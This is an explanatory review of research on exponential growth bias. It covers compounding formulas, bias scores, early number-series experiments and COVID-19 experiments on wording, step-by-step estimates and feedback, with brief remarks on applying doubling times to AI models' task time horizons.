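# Correcting exponential growth bias: what the experiments show and how far it applies to AI trends

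## How people misjudge compounding growth, and how the error is measured

Exponential growth bias, also called exponential growth neglect, is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage, often by treating its growth as linear. Psychologists began to measure it in the 1970s with series of numbers and graphs. Economists later connected it with borrowing and saving, and the COVID-19 pandemic turned attention to epidemics, whose early spread is often exponential. The literature on epidemics was still small in 2022. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) searched five databases for their systematic review, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, and kept about a dozen studies out of 365 records. Trends in AI capability are a newer case, and the bias is one possible explanation when expectations about AI lag behind events. The bias is best studied in household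 finance and easiest to see in a savings account.

### Linear growth, exponential growth and time to a threshold

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage. An account that starts with $30,000 and gains $3,000 every year grows linearly. If it instead gains 10% of its current balance each year, including earlier interest, it grows exponentially. Both accounts hold $33,000 after one year, and after two years they differ by only $300. After thirty years, the linear account holds $120,000 and the exponential one holds $523,482. The gap comes entirely from interest on earlier interest, and very little of it appears in the first few years.

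The growth rate is the percentage gained in each period, here 10%. The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double, and it leads to a compact formula:

N(t) = N0 · 2^(t/d)

The formula for steady exponential growth is N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d), where N0 is the starting amount, N(t) is the amount at time t, and d is the doubling time in the same units as t. The exponent t/d is the number of doublings so far. At 10% growth a year, the doubling time is about 7.27 years, so the amount doubles a little over four times in thirty years.

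Often the more useful question is when a quantity will reach some level. Solving the formula for t gives the time to threshold:

t = d · log2(K/N0)

K is the threshold, and log2(K/N0) is the number of doublings needed to reach it from the starting amount, N0. A target of $480,000 is sixteen times $30,000, or four doublings, so the account reaches it in about 29 years. Someone who assumes the account grows by $3,000 every year would expect it to take 150 years. Doubling the target to $960,000 adds one doubling time, about 7 years, to the correct answer and 160 years to the linear one.

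The same formulas can describe growth in AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. If newer models lengthen the horizon by a constant percentage per month, the horizon has a doubling time. Analysts must estimate this growth from data, whereas a bank sets its interest rate in a contract.

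### The founding experiments

In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) gave people the first terms of a growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. The series followed y = e^(bx), where e is about 2.718, x is the position in the series and b sets the speed of growth. With b = 1, the first five terms round to 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and the tenth rounds to 22,026.

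People's estimates fell far short of the correct values. In a follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) restated the result as a model: people correctly extended the series by a constant growth factor, but the factor was much too small. It reflected only a fraction of the true exponent b, typically less than a fifth. At exactly one fifth, a person continuing from the fifth term, 148, multiplies by 1.22 at each step instead of 2.72 and reaches about 400 for the tenth term, less than 2% of the correct value. According to Fansher and Adkins (2022), Wagenaar and Sagaria also found that people underestimated more when the exponent was larger.

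Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found much less misperception when people saw decreasing functions instead of increasing ones, with both numbers and graphs. About a quarter of the people who saw decreasing numbers matched the statistical norm. The researchers concluded that continuing a rising series is so hard that nearly everyone fails, which hides differences between people.

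Wagenaar and Timmers later based three experiments on a plant that spreads over a pond, in *The pond-and-duckweed problem* (1979). If duckweed doubles its area every day and fills the pond on day 30, it covers half the pond on day 29 and only about 3% on day 25. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, list the duckweed study among those that found the same pattern of underestimation as the 1975 work.

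Stango and Zinman (2009) introduced the subject to economics in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*. They defined the bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively" and extended the earlier model to loans with regular payments, where a biased borrower underestimates the cost of the debt. They then compared people's errors on an interest-rate question in two American household surveys, from 1977 and 1983, with their finances. According to Levy and Tasoff's summary, people with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to income, saved less, held a smaller share of their portfolios in stocks and had lower net worth. Their long-term debt relative to income was no different, as the model also predicted.

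This is a correlation based on one survey question, and respondents were not paid for correct answers. Levy and Tasoff point out that answering the question took several arithmetic steps and depended on respondents' beliefs about typical interest rates. A person could therefore get it wrong without misunderstanding compounding.

From 1977 onwards, Jones disputed the 1975 study's account of how people misjudge growth, arguing that they treat an exponential series as a polynomial, a curve such as y = x² whose percentage growth slows over time. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, defended the view that people recognise the curve as exponential and misjudge its parameters, but acknowledged that the mental computation was "less clear" than the underestimation itself. Levy and Tasoff objected that in the 1975 model a biased person underestimates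 growth even after a single period, before any compounding has happened, whereas three-quarters of their own sample got that case exactly right.

Another difficulty with the task is that five numbers do not determine the tenth. A person may reasonably expect growth to slow, given how growing things usually behave, and a low answer then reflects a different forecast rather than a miscalculation. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the "less than a fifth" figure holds in other settings.

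The three objections don't explain away the underestimation, because it also appears in tasks where the question states the growth rate and the rules of the account determine the curve. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), McKenzie and Liersch asked people, mostly undergraduates, about retirement saving, and a majority expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. Levy and Tasoff asked a representative American sample ten questions and paid them for accuracy. They estimated that about a third of people ignored compounding completely and that 96% underestimated it to some degree, although everyone took part online and could have used a financial calculator or asked a friend. The bias was unrelated to age or education.

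### The bias score

To compare answers across questions with different rates and periods, researchers need a common scale. Foltice (2015), in *How to Decrease the Amortization Bias*, uses one that he and Langer had developed, here called the bias score and written θ. It begins with a function that slides between the compound and the linear answer:

f(θ) = (i·t)^θ · ((1+i)^t − 1)^(1−θ) + 1

The interest rate per period is i, the number of periods is t, and f is the factor by which a person believes the money will grow. At θ = 0 the function reduces to (1+i)^t, the correct compound factor. At θ = 1 it reduces to 1 + i·t, the linear one. An answer A for a deposit P implies a growth factor of A/P, and solving for θ gives:

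θ = ln[((1+i)^t − 1) / (A/P − 1)] / ln[((1+i)^t − 1) / (i·t)]

Suppose a person says that $30,000 growing at 10% a year will be worth $125,000 after thirty years. The correct growth factor is 17.449, so the correct interest is 16.449 times the deposit. Linear interest is 3 times the deposit, and the person's answer implies 3.167 times. The score is ln(16.449/3.167) divided by ln(16.449/3), or 1.648/1.702, which is about 0.97. A purely linear answer would score 1, so this person's estimate is almost linear.

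| Answer | Bias score θ | Error in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | 1.00 | 403,482 too low |
| $125,000 | 0.97 | 398,482 too low |
| $247,000 | 0.48 | 276,482 too low |
| $523,482 | 0.00 | none |
| $800,000 | −0.26 | 276,518 too high |

The θ scale is based on ratios, so equal steps in θ are not equal steps in dollars. An answer of $247,000 scores near one half, although in dollars it is much closer to the linear answer than to the correct one.

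Foltice needed the score mainly for loans, where the bias takes a less familiar form. Early payments on a loan go mostly to interest, so the debt shrinks slowly at first. Halfway through a 30-year loan of $200,000 at 6%, with equal yearly payments, the borrower still owes about $141,000. Someone who assumes the debt falls by the same amount each year would guess $100,000, which scores 1 on the loan version of the scale.

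The scoring formula for savings can't score an answer at or below the deposit, and the loan version can't score a debt at or above the original loan. In an earlier experiment by Foltice and Langer, some students who knew how to calculate savings with a formula applied a variant of it to loans and reported balances well above the original loan.

Other researchers use different scales, so scores can't be compared directly across studies. Levy and Tasoff measure accuracy, where 1 is a correct perception and 0 is a linear one. Their model treats a biased person as assuming that only part of the interest earns further interest. On their scale, the $125,000 answer has an accuracy of about 0.18, which looks noticeably less biased than a θ of 0.97. An improvement of 0.2 in one study may therefore be larger or smaller than the same improvement in another.

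### Three different errors

A low answer can come from computing a known rate wrongly, assuming the wrong rate, or assuming the wrong shape of curve. Researchers often cannot tell which from the score alone. A saver who compounds correctly but uses a rate of 7% instead of 10% expects about $228,000 after thirty years and scores 0.54. Another saver notices that the account gains $3,000 in the first year and $3,300 in the second, and assumes that the yearly gain will keep rising by $300. This produces a quadratic curve that ends at $250,500, for a score of 0.47. The two savers need different help even though their scores are close.

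Savings questions state the growth rate, so the typical error is in calculating with it. Even here, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, separate arithmetic problems from conceptual ones. Arithmetic help is most useful to people who know what to calculate, but they found that people's willingness to pay for it was barely related to how much it would benefit them. Knowing what to calculate can also be specific to the task. More than 90% of the business students Foltice tested could reliably solve savings questions with a calculator, but none could calculate a loan balance. Some errors in these tasks have nothing to do with compounding. When Levy and Tasoff asked about an account with regular contributions, a third of the answers were lower than the sum of the contributions.

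People can get the growth rate wrong whenever they must infer it from past data, as in the number-series experiments of the 1970s. A calculator doesn't prevent this error, because it compounds whatever rate it is given. A longer record may not help either, judging by the title of Wagenaar and Timmers's 1978 paper.

The evidence that people assume the wrong shape for exponential growth comes partly from graphs. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. People extended the linear trends precisely and with little bias, so they had no general difficulty with extrapolation. They sometimes mistook noisy exponential data for a quadratic curve, which is close to what Jones had proposed decades earlier. This suggests that Jones and Keren, who disagreed about the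 error, may each be partly right.

Assuming the wrong growth curve can also make an estimate too high. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, remark that most or all exponential processes have a limited carrying capacity, and that a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, may describe the long run better. Anyone who extends an exponential past the point where growth levels off will overestimate, even if their arithmetic is perfect. Readers of an AI trend have to judge both the growth rate and the shape of the curve, because neither is set by a contract.

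### Guessing higher and judging better

Because most people guess too low, almost anything that raises their guesses will appear to reduce the bias. Suppose everyone in a group answers $125,000 to the savings question, and after a lesson half answer $247,000 and half answer $800,000. The group's average answer is now almost exactly right, but each person is still wrong by more than half the correct amount. The average miss has fallen from about $398,000 to about $277,000, a much smaller improvement than the group average suggests.

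A fair test therefore needs to measure both the direction of each person's error and its size regardless of direction, called the absolute error. Absolute error shows whether people came closer to the truth, and direction shows whether those who still miss are now too low or too high. Absolute error also shows whether a general upward nudge has made people who were already right less accurate. Foltice tied his prizes to average absolute percentage error, so his students had no reason to inflate all their answers.

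An overshoot is an estimate that a remedy has raised above the correct value. On the savings question, it has a negative bias score, like the $800,000 answer in the table. A saver who overshoots counts on more money than they will have.

Overreaction is a belief or decision stronger than the evidence for the trend supports, given its uncertainty. It can occur without overshoot. For example, an official might extend a measured trend correctly to a date, then commit a budget to that date as though the doubling time were certain and the trend could not change. The bias score would show no error, because it compares an estimate with a known correct answer and does not measure confidence.

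## Experiments on wording: growth rates, doubling times and time to a threshold

The easiest remedy for exponential growth bias is to reword the facts, without training the reader. "Cases grow by 26% a day" and "cases double every three days" describe the same epidemic. Similarly, a health office can announce how many cases to expect in a month or how long it will take the country to reach a million. Psychologists call a choice between equivalent presentations framing. Timmers and Wagenaar had found in 1977 that people misjudge a falling series less than a rising one, which gave some reason to think that the form of a growth problem matters. The most direct test came in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

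### One epidemic in four versions

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 students at Swiss universities about an imaginary epidemic. None of them studied mathematics, science or engineering. The study ran online on 25 and 26 March 2020, while Swiss schools and non-essential shops were closed. The researchers paid each participant a flat 10 Swiss francs and asked for intuitive answers without a calculator.

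In the scenario, a country has 974 cases. Without countermeasures, cases grow by 26% a day, which means they double every three days and reach about a million after 30 days. Measures such as hand-washing and social distancing would slow growth to 9% a day, so cases would double every eight days. The country would then have about 13,000 cases after 30 days and would reach a million after about 80 days, 50 days later than without the measures.

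Each student saw one of four versions, assigned at random. Each version gave either the growth rate or the doubling time, and asked for either the number of cases after 30 days or the time until one million cases. Every student answered three questions, about fast growth, slow growth, and the benefit of moving from fast to slow growth. The percentages below are the shares of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit, with the median answer in brackets. In the versions that asked for a time, students underestimated growth if the time they gave was too long.

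| Wording | Fast growth | Slow growth | Benefit of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, number of cases | 90% (15,000 cases) | 65% (5,000 cases) | 94% (8,600 cases avoided) |
| Doubling time, number of cases | 67% (256,000 cases) | 41% (15,000 cases) | 87% (82,000 cases avoided) |
| Growth rate, time to a million | 42% (30 days) | 54% (90 days) | 44% (60 days gained) |
| Doubling time, time to a million | 21% (30 days) | 28% (80 days) | 36% (50 days gained) |
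| Correct answer | about 1,000,000 cases, or 30 days | about 13,000 cases, or 80 days | about 985,000 cases, or 50 days |

For fast growth, the share of underestimates was 70 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 61 to 79) with the best wording, which gave a doubling time and asked for the time to a threshold, than with the worst, which gave a growth rate and asked for the number of cases. Replacing the growth rate with a doubling time lowered the share by 24 points when the question asked for cases and by about 22 when it asked for time. Asking for time instead of cases lowered it by 48 points with growth rates and 46 with doubling times.

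The pattern was less clear for slow growth. Students who saw a growth rate and a time question underestimated more often (54%) than students who saw a doubling time and a case question (41%), though the confidence interval for that difference just includes zero. Schonger and Sele chose group sizes that could detect differences of about 20 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

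### Counting doublings

A student who sees a daily growth rate of 26% has to multiply 974 by 1.26 thirty times, and few people have a mental shortcut for that. With a three-day doubling time, the student only has to double 974 ten times to cover the 30 days. Rounding 974 up to 1,000 gives 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and so on, reaching 1,024,000 at the tenth doubling.

The median answer with doubling times is 256,000, the eighth step of this series. The typical student seems to have started correctly and stopped two doublings early, although the answers alone can't prove this. The median answer with growth rates, 15,000, corresponds to only about four doublings. On the bias score, where 1 is a linear answer and 0 a correct one, the median falls from 0.87 with growth rates to 0.28 with doubling times.

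The numbers made counting doublings unusually easy, because three divides 30 evenly and ten doublings of 974 come to almost exactly a million. Counting is harder with slow growth. Thirty days contain 3.75 doublings of eight days each, so a person who counts gets about 8,000 cases on day 24 and about 16,000 on day 32, and has to estimate a value in between. Most students managed this. Their median of 15,000 was slightly above the correct 13,105, so the typical error was small and had changed from an underestimate to an overestimate.

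Official figures often come as growth rates, which readers have to convert. Schonger and Sele (2021) recommend the rule of 72, which means dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate to get the approximate doubling time. They also suggest that regulators who require lenders to disclose an annual percentage rate should consider requiring doubling times or final amounts as well.

The rule works well for 9%, where it gives 8.0 days against an exact 8.04. It works less well for 26%, where it gives about 2.8 days and the exact figure is 3.0. That small discrepancy compounds. Someone who applied the rule to the fast epidemic and then calculated perfectly would predict 1.78 million cases after 30 days, an overshoot of 78%. For rates this high, the exact formula is safer:

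d = ln(2) / ln(1 + r)

Here r is the growth rate per period as a decimal, so 26% is 0.26, and d is the doubling time measured in the same periods.

### Better understanding or an easier answer scale?

Asking for time also changes the arithmetic, because the doubling time is in the exponent of the formula for the number of cases but is a multiplier in the formula for the time to a threshold. Suppose cases double every three days and reach one million on day 30, but a student believes they double every four days. She will predict about 176,000 cases on day 30, which is 82% too low, and expect the millionth case on day 40, which is 33% too late. The same mistaken belief produces both errors, but the error looks much smaller in days.

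So some of the improvement might come from the change of scale rather than from better understanding. A change of scale can shrink an error but can't turn an underestimate into a correct answer, so the results allow a rough check. The median case estimate with growth rates, 15,000, implies a doubling time of 7.6 days. If students had carried the same belief into the time question, their median answer would have been about 76 days, and about 90% of them would still have overestimated the time. The actual median was 30 days, and 42% overestimated the time.

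Linear thinking also almost disappeared among students asked for a time instead of a number of cases. Someone thinking strictly linearly would add 26% of the original 974 cases every day, and so expect 8,571 cases after 30 days and the millionth case after almost eleven years. Among students who saw growth rates, a quarter of those asked for the number of cases answered 8,000 or less, while 99% of those asked for the time expected the millionth case earlier than a linear thinker would.

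People therefore expressed different beliefs when asked the time question, but this doesn't show whether those beliefs were more accurate. The study's preprint, Schonger and Sele's *How to better communicate exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gives the range of the middle half of answers in each group. Answers to the case and time questions can be compared by converting each one into the doubling time it implies.

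| Wording | Fast growth, correct 3 days: median (middle half) | Slow growth, correct 8 days: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, number of cases | 7.6 (4.5 to 9.9) | 12.7 (6.1 to 19.0) |
| Doubling time, number of cases | 3.7 (3.0 to 5.5) | 7.6 (6.9 to 9.9) |
| Growth rate, time to a million | 3.0 (1.4 to 6.0) | 9.0 (3.5 to 17.2) |
| Doubling time, time to a million | 3.0 (2.0 to 3.0) | 8.0 (5.0 to 8.8) |

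When students were given growth rates, asking for the time to a threshold instead of the number of cases made the median answer correct but spread the answers more widely. For fast growth, the upper quartile was 4.3 times the lower quartile, compared with 2.2 times when the question asked for cases. A quarter of these students expected a million cases within 14 days, when there would have been about 25,000. Another quarter expected it to take 60 days or more, by which time uninterrupted doubling would have produced a billion. The median was correct largely because the early and late answers balanced.

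This looks more like guessing than calculation. A month is a natural guess for someone with no method, and it happened to be right. The wording of the time question may also have helped, since mentioning a million cases suggests that the epidemic could plausibly grow that large. For slow growth, the correct answer of 80 days is a less obvious guess. The median answer was 90 days, and slightly more than half of the students gave too long a time.

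Doubling times made the answers more accurate as well as higher. For both speeds of growth and both kinds of question, the middle half of the answers covered a narrower range with doubling times than with growth rates, and the median was as close to the truth or closer. This improvement in accuracy is better evidence of a real gain in understanding than the higher answers are. Even with the best wording, a quarter of the students expected a million cases within 20 days, when there would have been about 99,000. More of the students given this wording chose a date well before the true one than after it.

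Schonger and Sele rank the wordings by the share of people who underestimate, which counts an overestimate of any size as unbiased. The wide scatter of the answers therefore weakens the case for the time question when people know only the growth rate.

The easier scale may still be useful. If a hospital needs to install equipment before cases reach a threshold, it needs an estimate of the time remaining, so the relevant error is in days. But if it has to decide how many beds to buy for a given date, it still needs the number of cases, and a modest error in the doubling time will again produce a large error in that number.

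### The benefit of slowing growth

The question about the benefit of countermeasures is closer to a real decision than the other two, because policy usually involves a choice between two growth rates. To find the number of cases avoided, participants have to subtract the slow-growth total from the fast-growth total, which gives about 985,000. There is a shortcut for calculating the time gained, since the epidemic needs ten doublings to reach a million at either speed. The measures make each doubling take five days longer, so the country gains 50 days.

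Most of the improvement came from asking about time instead of cases avoided. Showing students doubling times instead of growth rates raised their median estimate of cases avoided from 8,600 to 82,000, but 87% still underestimated the benefit, compared with 94% of those who saw growth rates. When the question asked about time, 44% underestimated the benefit with growth rates and 36% with doubling times.

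It also produced overestimates. Students who saw growth rates gave a median of 60 days gained, about a fifth too many, and a quarter of them answered 120 days or more. A government that planned on 120 days would run out of time ten weeks early. Students who saw doubling times gave a median of 50 days, and the middle half of their answers ran from 30 to 70. The difference between the two medians was not statistically significant, so the study gives only weak evidence that doubling times prevent the overestimate, although the narrower spread of answers also supports this.

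At the time, according to Medical Xpress' *Grasping exponential growth* (2020), the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health said little about how much time measures against the epidemic could gain, and the media mostly reported case numbers.

Schonger and Sele's 2021 paper looks more closely at why the benefit is so hard to judge. It reanalyses the two case versions of the same experiment, so it is not a replication. Every student had estimated the fast total, the slow total and the benefit, which should equal the difference between the two totals. A student who misjudged both totals could still subtract one from the other correctly.

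Among students who were asked first about the benefit of slowing growth, Schonger and Sele found that the estimated benefit was about 37% of the difference between the student's own estimates of the two totals when the questions used growth rates, and about 14% when they used doubling times. The students therefore underestimated the benefit by more than their own beliefs about growth implied. Doubling times improved their estimates of the two totals much more than their estimates of the benefit.

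The calculation leaves out students whose estimated benefit was larger than their own fast-growth total, which probably makes the figures somewhat too low. A simpler count in the 2020 paper includes these students, and its result is in the same direction. In that count, 66% of the students who saw growth rates and 76% of those who saw doubling times estimated a benefit smaller than the difference between their own totals.

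The order of the questions had a large effect. When students estimated the two totals first, the benefit rose to 69% of the difference with growth rates and 81% with doubling times. Apparently few people split the problem into parts unless prompted, and other researchers have tested stepwise estimates as a remedy for this reason.

### Knowing about the bias

After the three estimates, the students saw the fast-growth question again and judged how most other participants had answered it. In the case versions, 83% of those who saw growth rates thought the others had guessed too low, and 90% had guessed too low themselves. Among those who saw doubling times, 91% thought the others had guessed too low, and 67% had done so themselves. The 2021 paper describes the typical participant as a woman in her twenties who studies law, medicine or architecture, rates her mathematics as average, and expects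 most of her peers to underestimate.

One possible explanation is that people recognise the error in others but not in themselves. In an experiment that paid for performance, Cordes and colleagues found that participants strongly overestimated the accuracy of their own intuitive judgments of growth. Hochschule Luzern (2020), the university where Schonger teaches, reported that Schonger and Sele already knew from other experiments that people who have heard of the bias still underestimate growth, and concluded that explaining it does little to help.

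Schonger and Sele's own result is narrower than that, because they measured awareness of the bias without trying to create it. They also measured it after participants had made their estimates, when looking at the question again may have made them aware of the bias. The result shows that people can know about the bias and still have it, but not how large their errors would have been if they had never heard of it. Measuring the effect of a warning requires an experiment that warns some people and not others.

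The paper does not discuss a mismatch in the versions that asked for a time. In both, 66% of the students thought that most others had given too long a time, but only 42% had done so with growth rates and 21% with doubling times. The median answer was correct in both groups, so moving the median of 30 days earlier to correct for the bias would have made it wrong. The students seem to have applied a general belief about human error to a question where it no longer held. Knowing about the bias is a poor guide to how far to adjust a particular estimate, and it can lead people to overcorrect when the wording has already removed the error.

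### Limits and replications

All the evidence from the four versions comes from one sample of students over two days when exponential growth was in the news. The versions used only one starting number, one threshold and two growth rates. The flat fee gave the students no reason to cheat with a calculator, but also no financial reason to think hard.

The scenario was also simpler than real trends in two ways. The students did not have to recognise the growth as exponential, because the question specified a constant growth rate. Schonger and Sele (2021) warn that people often believe exponential growth is always fast, and may therefore miss it early on, when the numbers are still small. The students also did not have to estimate the rate from data, as analysts of AI models' time horizons must, and none of the four wordings conveys how uncertain such an estimate is.

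The study did not follow up with participants, and it did not test whether people learn to convert growth rates into doubling times for themselves. The lack of follow-up matters if the goal is to teach people this skill, but it hardly matters for readers of a well-worded report, because they can refer back to the helpful wording.

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of all four versions. Khan, Mukherjee and Levine (2022) tested 300 people for a conference poster, *Finding Effective Communication Formats to Correct the Exponential Growth Bias*. They reported that people who understood exponential growth better were more willing to follow measures against COVID-19, but their abstract does not rank the formats. Berg and colleagues considered the studies of growth bias in epidemics too different in their methods and measures to combine statistically.

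The closest independent evidence is less favourable to doubling times. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) describes online experiments that Lammers and colleagues ran with American adults in mid-March 2020. Participants were told the number of infected people and the doubling time, then estimated how the number had changed over the preceding days and how it would change over the next 15. They still saw the growth in "largely linear terms". The tasks and samples differ too much for a direct comparison with the Swiss results, and Lammers and colleagues did not set out to compare doubling times with growth rates. Their participants might have been even more biased if given a growth rate, but the doubling time alone clearly did not get most of them to count the doublings.

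## Experiments with warnings, intermediate steps and feedback

If a doubling time alone doesn't get people to count the doublings, researchers can warn them about the error, lead them through the count, or show them how far off their last guess was. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three experiments that tried the first two methods in the second half of March 2020, with Americans recruited through Amazon's MTurk, a website for small paid tasks. Each experiment had more than 500 participants, according to a University of Cologne press release, *Study suggests understanding of exponential growth helps people accept need*.

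The first experiment measured the bias without offering participants any help. They estimated the total number of American cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. A good remedy therefore had to make the estimated curve steeper, because raising every estimate would have made the early ones less accurate.

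### A warning that included a doubling time

In the second experiment, participants estimated the daily totals from 17 to 23 March. Half of them first read, in three sentences, that many people forget the virus spreads faster each day, that many wrongly assume a steady pace, and that in the United States "the number of corona patients doubles and keeps doubling every three days". The other half were not given this text.

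The warned group's estimates curved upwards more than the control group's (P = 0.001), while the straight-line part of their growth did not differ significantly (P = 0.104). This suggests the warning changed the shape of growth people had in mind, which is better than just making them raise every estimate. The warning only partly corrected the bias.

Some of the remaining error may have come from the three-day doubling time given in the warning. Two other studies quote American case counts of 4,661 on 17 March and about 25,000 on 22 March, which imply a doubling time of roughly two days. A participant who knew the first count and correctly applied a three-day doubling time would have estimated only about 14,800 cases for 22 March. This comparison is rough because the two counts may come from different databases.

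The experiment also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the doubling time, because only the warned group was given the doubling time. The doubling time probably mattered, since a reader who gets only a warning learns to adjust upwards but not by how much, and the right amount varies widely. If someone adds the starting amount once per doubling time instead of doubling, the correct answer is 1.3 times theirs after two doublings, 5.3 times after five and 93 times after ten.

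### One estimate, step by step

In the third experiment, all participants read the current number of infections and were told that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Lammers and colleagues asked half of them to first estimate the number at four intermediate points, three days apart. The control group had the same statistics but gave only the final estimate, so this design isolates the effect of the steps much better than the second experiment isolates the effect of the warning.

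The steps divide one hard question into five easy ones. The example in the table starts with 50,000 cases, the figure Jäckle and Ettensperger used when they repeated the experiment in Germany, and follows three people through the same 15 days.

| Days ahead | Doubles each time | Adds 50,000 each time | Multiplies by 1.8 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 6 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 162,000 |
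| 9 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 291,600 |
| 12 | 800,000 | 250,000 | 524,880 |
| 15 | 1,600,000 | 300,000 | 944,784 |

The intermediate question gives the linear thinker in the second column a chance to notice the mistake at day 6, because 150,000 is plainly not twice 100,000. The person in the last column is cautious at every step, using a multiplier that is slightly too small. Writing down the steps does not correct that error, which compounds until the final estimate is 41% too low.

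Participants who worked through intermediate steps gave final estimates 173% higher on average than the control group's, or 2.73 times as high (P < 0.0001). This doesn't show how close either group came to the correct answer, which after five doublings is 32 times the starting number. If the stepwise group was right on average, the control group averaged 37% of the correct answer, which would be good for unaided intuition. If the control group instead averaged the linear answer, six times the starting number, the stepwise group averaged about half of the correct answer. *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (Banerjee and Majumdar, 2020) states that the steps did not eliminate the bias.

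Jäckle and Ettensperger reanalysed the American data for *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* and found many implausibly high answers at the first step. They suspect that 10–15% of participants did not read the question properly or answered at random. Random answers to this question are mostly too high, so they raise the average and can make a group look more accurate than its typical member.

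Jäckle and Ettensperger's own experiment, with 124 German political science students in November 2020, had less of this problem. The spread of the answers grew steadily from step to step, as it should. The group with steps gave estimates 142% higher than the control group's, a gain similar to the American one, although its intermediate estimates were consistently lower. But the German version also changed the help participants received. Students in the stepwise group read that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, while the control group saw only two case counts, three days apart. Jäckle and Ettensperger acknowledge that the hint that growth was exponential might have raised the estimates. They consider this unlikely, since by then nearly everyone in Germany had heard that the virus spread exponentially. But people can have heard that and still not know how to project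 from two case counts, so the hint may still explain the result.

Neither experiment asked participants to consider that the doubling time might change. In the German problem, the correct answer for 9 April 2020 was 1.6 million cases. The actual American total two days later was 556,676, according to the data Banerjee and Majumdar used. Growth had slowed, so a student who did the exercise perfectly would have predicted about three times as many cases as there were. The steps help people work out what a trend implies if it continues, but they don't help people judge whether it will continue.

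Support for restrictions also rose in both American experiments. Lammers and colleagues report these changes as P-values, 0.019 for the warning and 0.024 for the steps. With 500 people in two equal groups, P-values of this size correspond to a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a small effect. In a larger sample, the difference would be smaller still. In Germany, the steps raised approval of contact restrictions by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale, after adjustment for politics, gender and other differences. They did not significantly change approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks or hybrid teaching. One clear result among four measures in a small sample is fairly weak evidence, though contact restrictions are the closest of the four to what the American participants were asked about.

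### Steps, feedback and forecasts compared

Banerjee and Majumdar recruited 700 people in India, also through MTurk, and asked them to predict real case counts in an unnamed country. The data came from the United States, starting on 7 March 2020. Participants saw 338 cases on day 0, 1,312 on day 5 and 4,661 on day 10, but no growth rate or doubling time. A prediction within 5% of the actual number earned a 50-cent bonus.

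The baseline group predicted day 35 directly. A second group predicted days 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 in turn, with no other help. Two more groups took the same steps but learned the actual count and the size of their error after each prediction, one group in numbers and the other on a graph. The last group also took these steps, but before each prediction they saw a range from an exponential model and read that it had a 90% chance of containing the true number.

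After predicting, participants also decided how much of 50 cents to invest in the country's stock market.

| Group | Average prediction for day 35 | Share of actual count | Invested for day 35, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 33,325 | 6% | 45 |
| Steps only | 118,844 | 21% | 31 |
| Steps, feedback in numbers | 495,668 | 89% | 16 |
| Steps, feedback on a graph | 500,233 | 90% | 15 |
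| Steps, with forecast range | 480,460 | 86% | 19 |
| Actual count | 556,676 | 100% | |

The last three groups look even better in the working paper's summary of errors, which lists average shortfalls of 4% or less. Those figures don't quite match the average predictions, but by either measure the three groups' predictions were close to correct.

Steps alone made the average prediction 3.6 times as high, but it was still only about a fifth of the actual count. The average implies that people multiplied by about 1.9 for every five days, compared with 1.5 in the baseline group, although the counts they had just seen had grown by factors of 3.9 and 3.6. People also used too small a growth factor in the 1970s experiments, where Wagenaar and Timmers noted that continuing a series year by year made people no more sensitive to growth than predicting the final value directly. The Indian participants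 did gain something from the steps, so the two results don't fully agree. Both suggest that steps work best when people already know what to do at each one, as they do when told to double a number but not when asked to continue a series of three numbers.

Feedback seems to have almost eliminated the bias, but the groups did not face the same final task. People who received feedback knew the true count for day 30 before they predicted day 35, so they were predicting only five days ahead. The group with steps alone had seen no true count since day 10, 25 days before the final date, and was building on its own earlier guesses. Cases grew by a factor of about 2.6 every five days between days 10 and 35, so a participant who assumed no growth and repeated the day-30 count would have reached 38% of the final total. That is closer than the average prediction of the group with steps alone.

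A fairer measure divides the error at each step by the actual increase over those five days. With feedback, this averaged about 0.36, so people expected about two thirds of the growth that came next. The stepwise group averaged 1.48. An error above 1 means that a prediction was lower than the actual count five days earlier, which can easily happen when people don't see that count. Feedback therefore kept errors from accumulating, but people still underestimated the growth in each step.

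The extra data points probably didn't help simply because there were more of them. Wagenaar and Timmers showed students three, five or seven points covering the same stretch of an exponential series, and those who saw seven gave answers about a third as high as those who saw three. Their extra points filled in a range the students already knew, whereas the feedback in India moved the starting point closer to the target.

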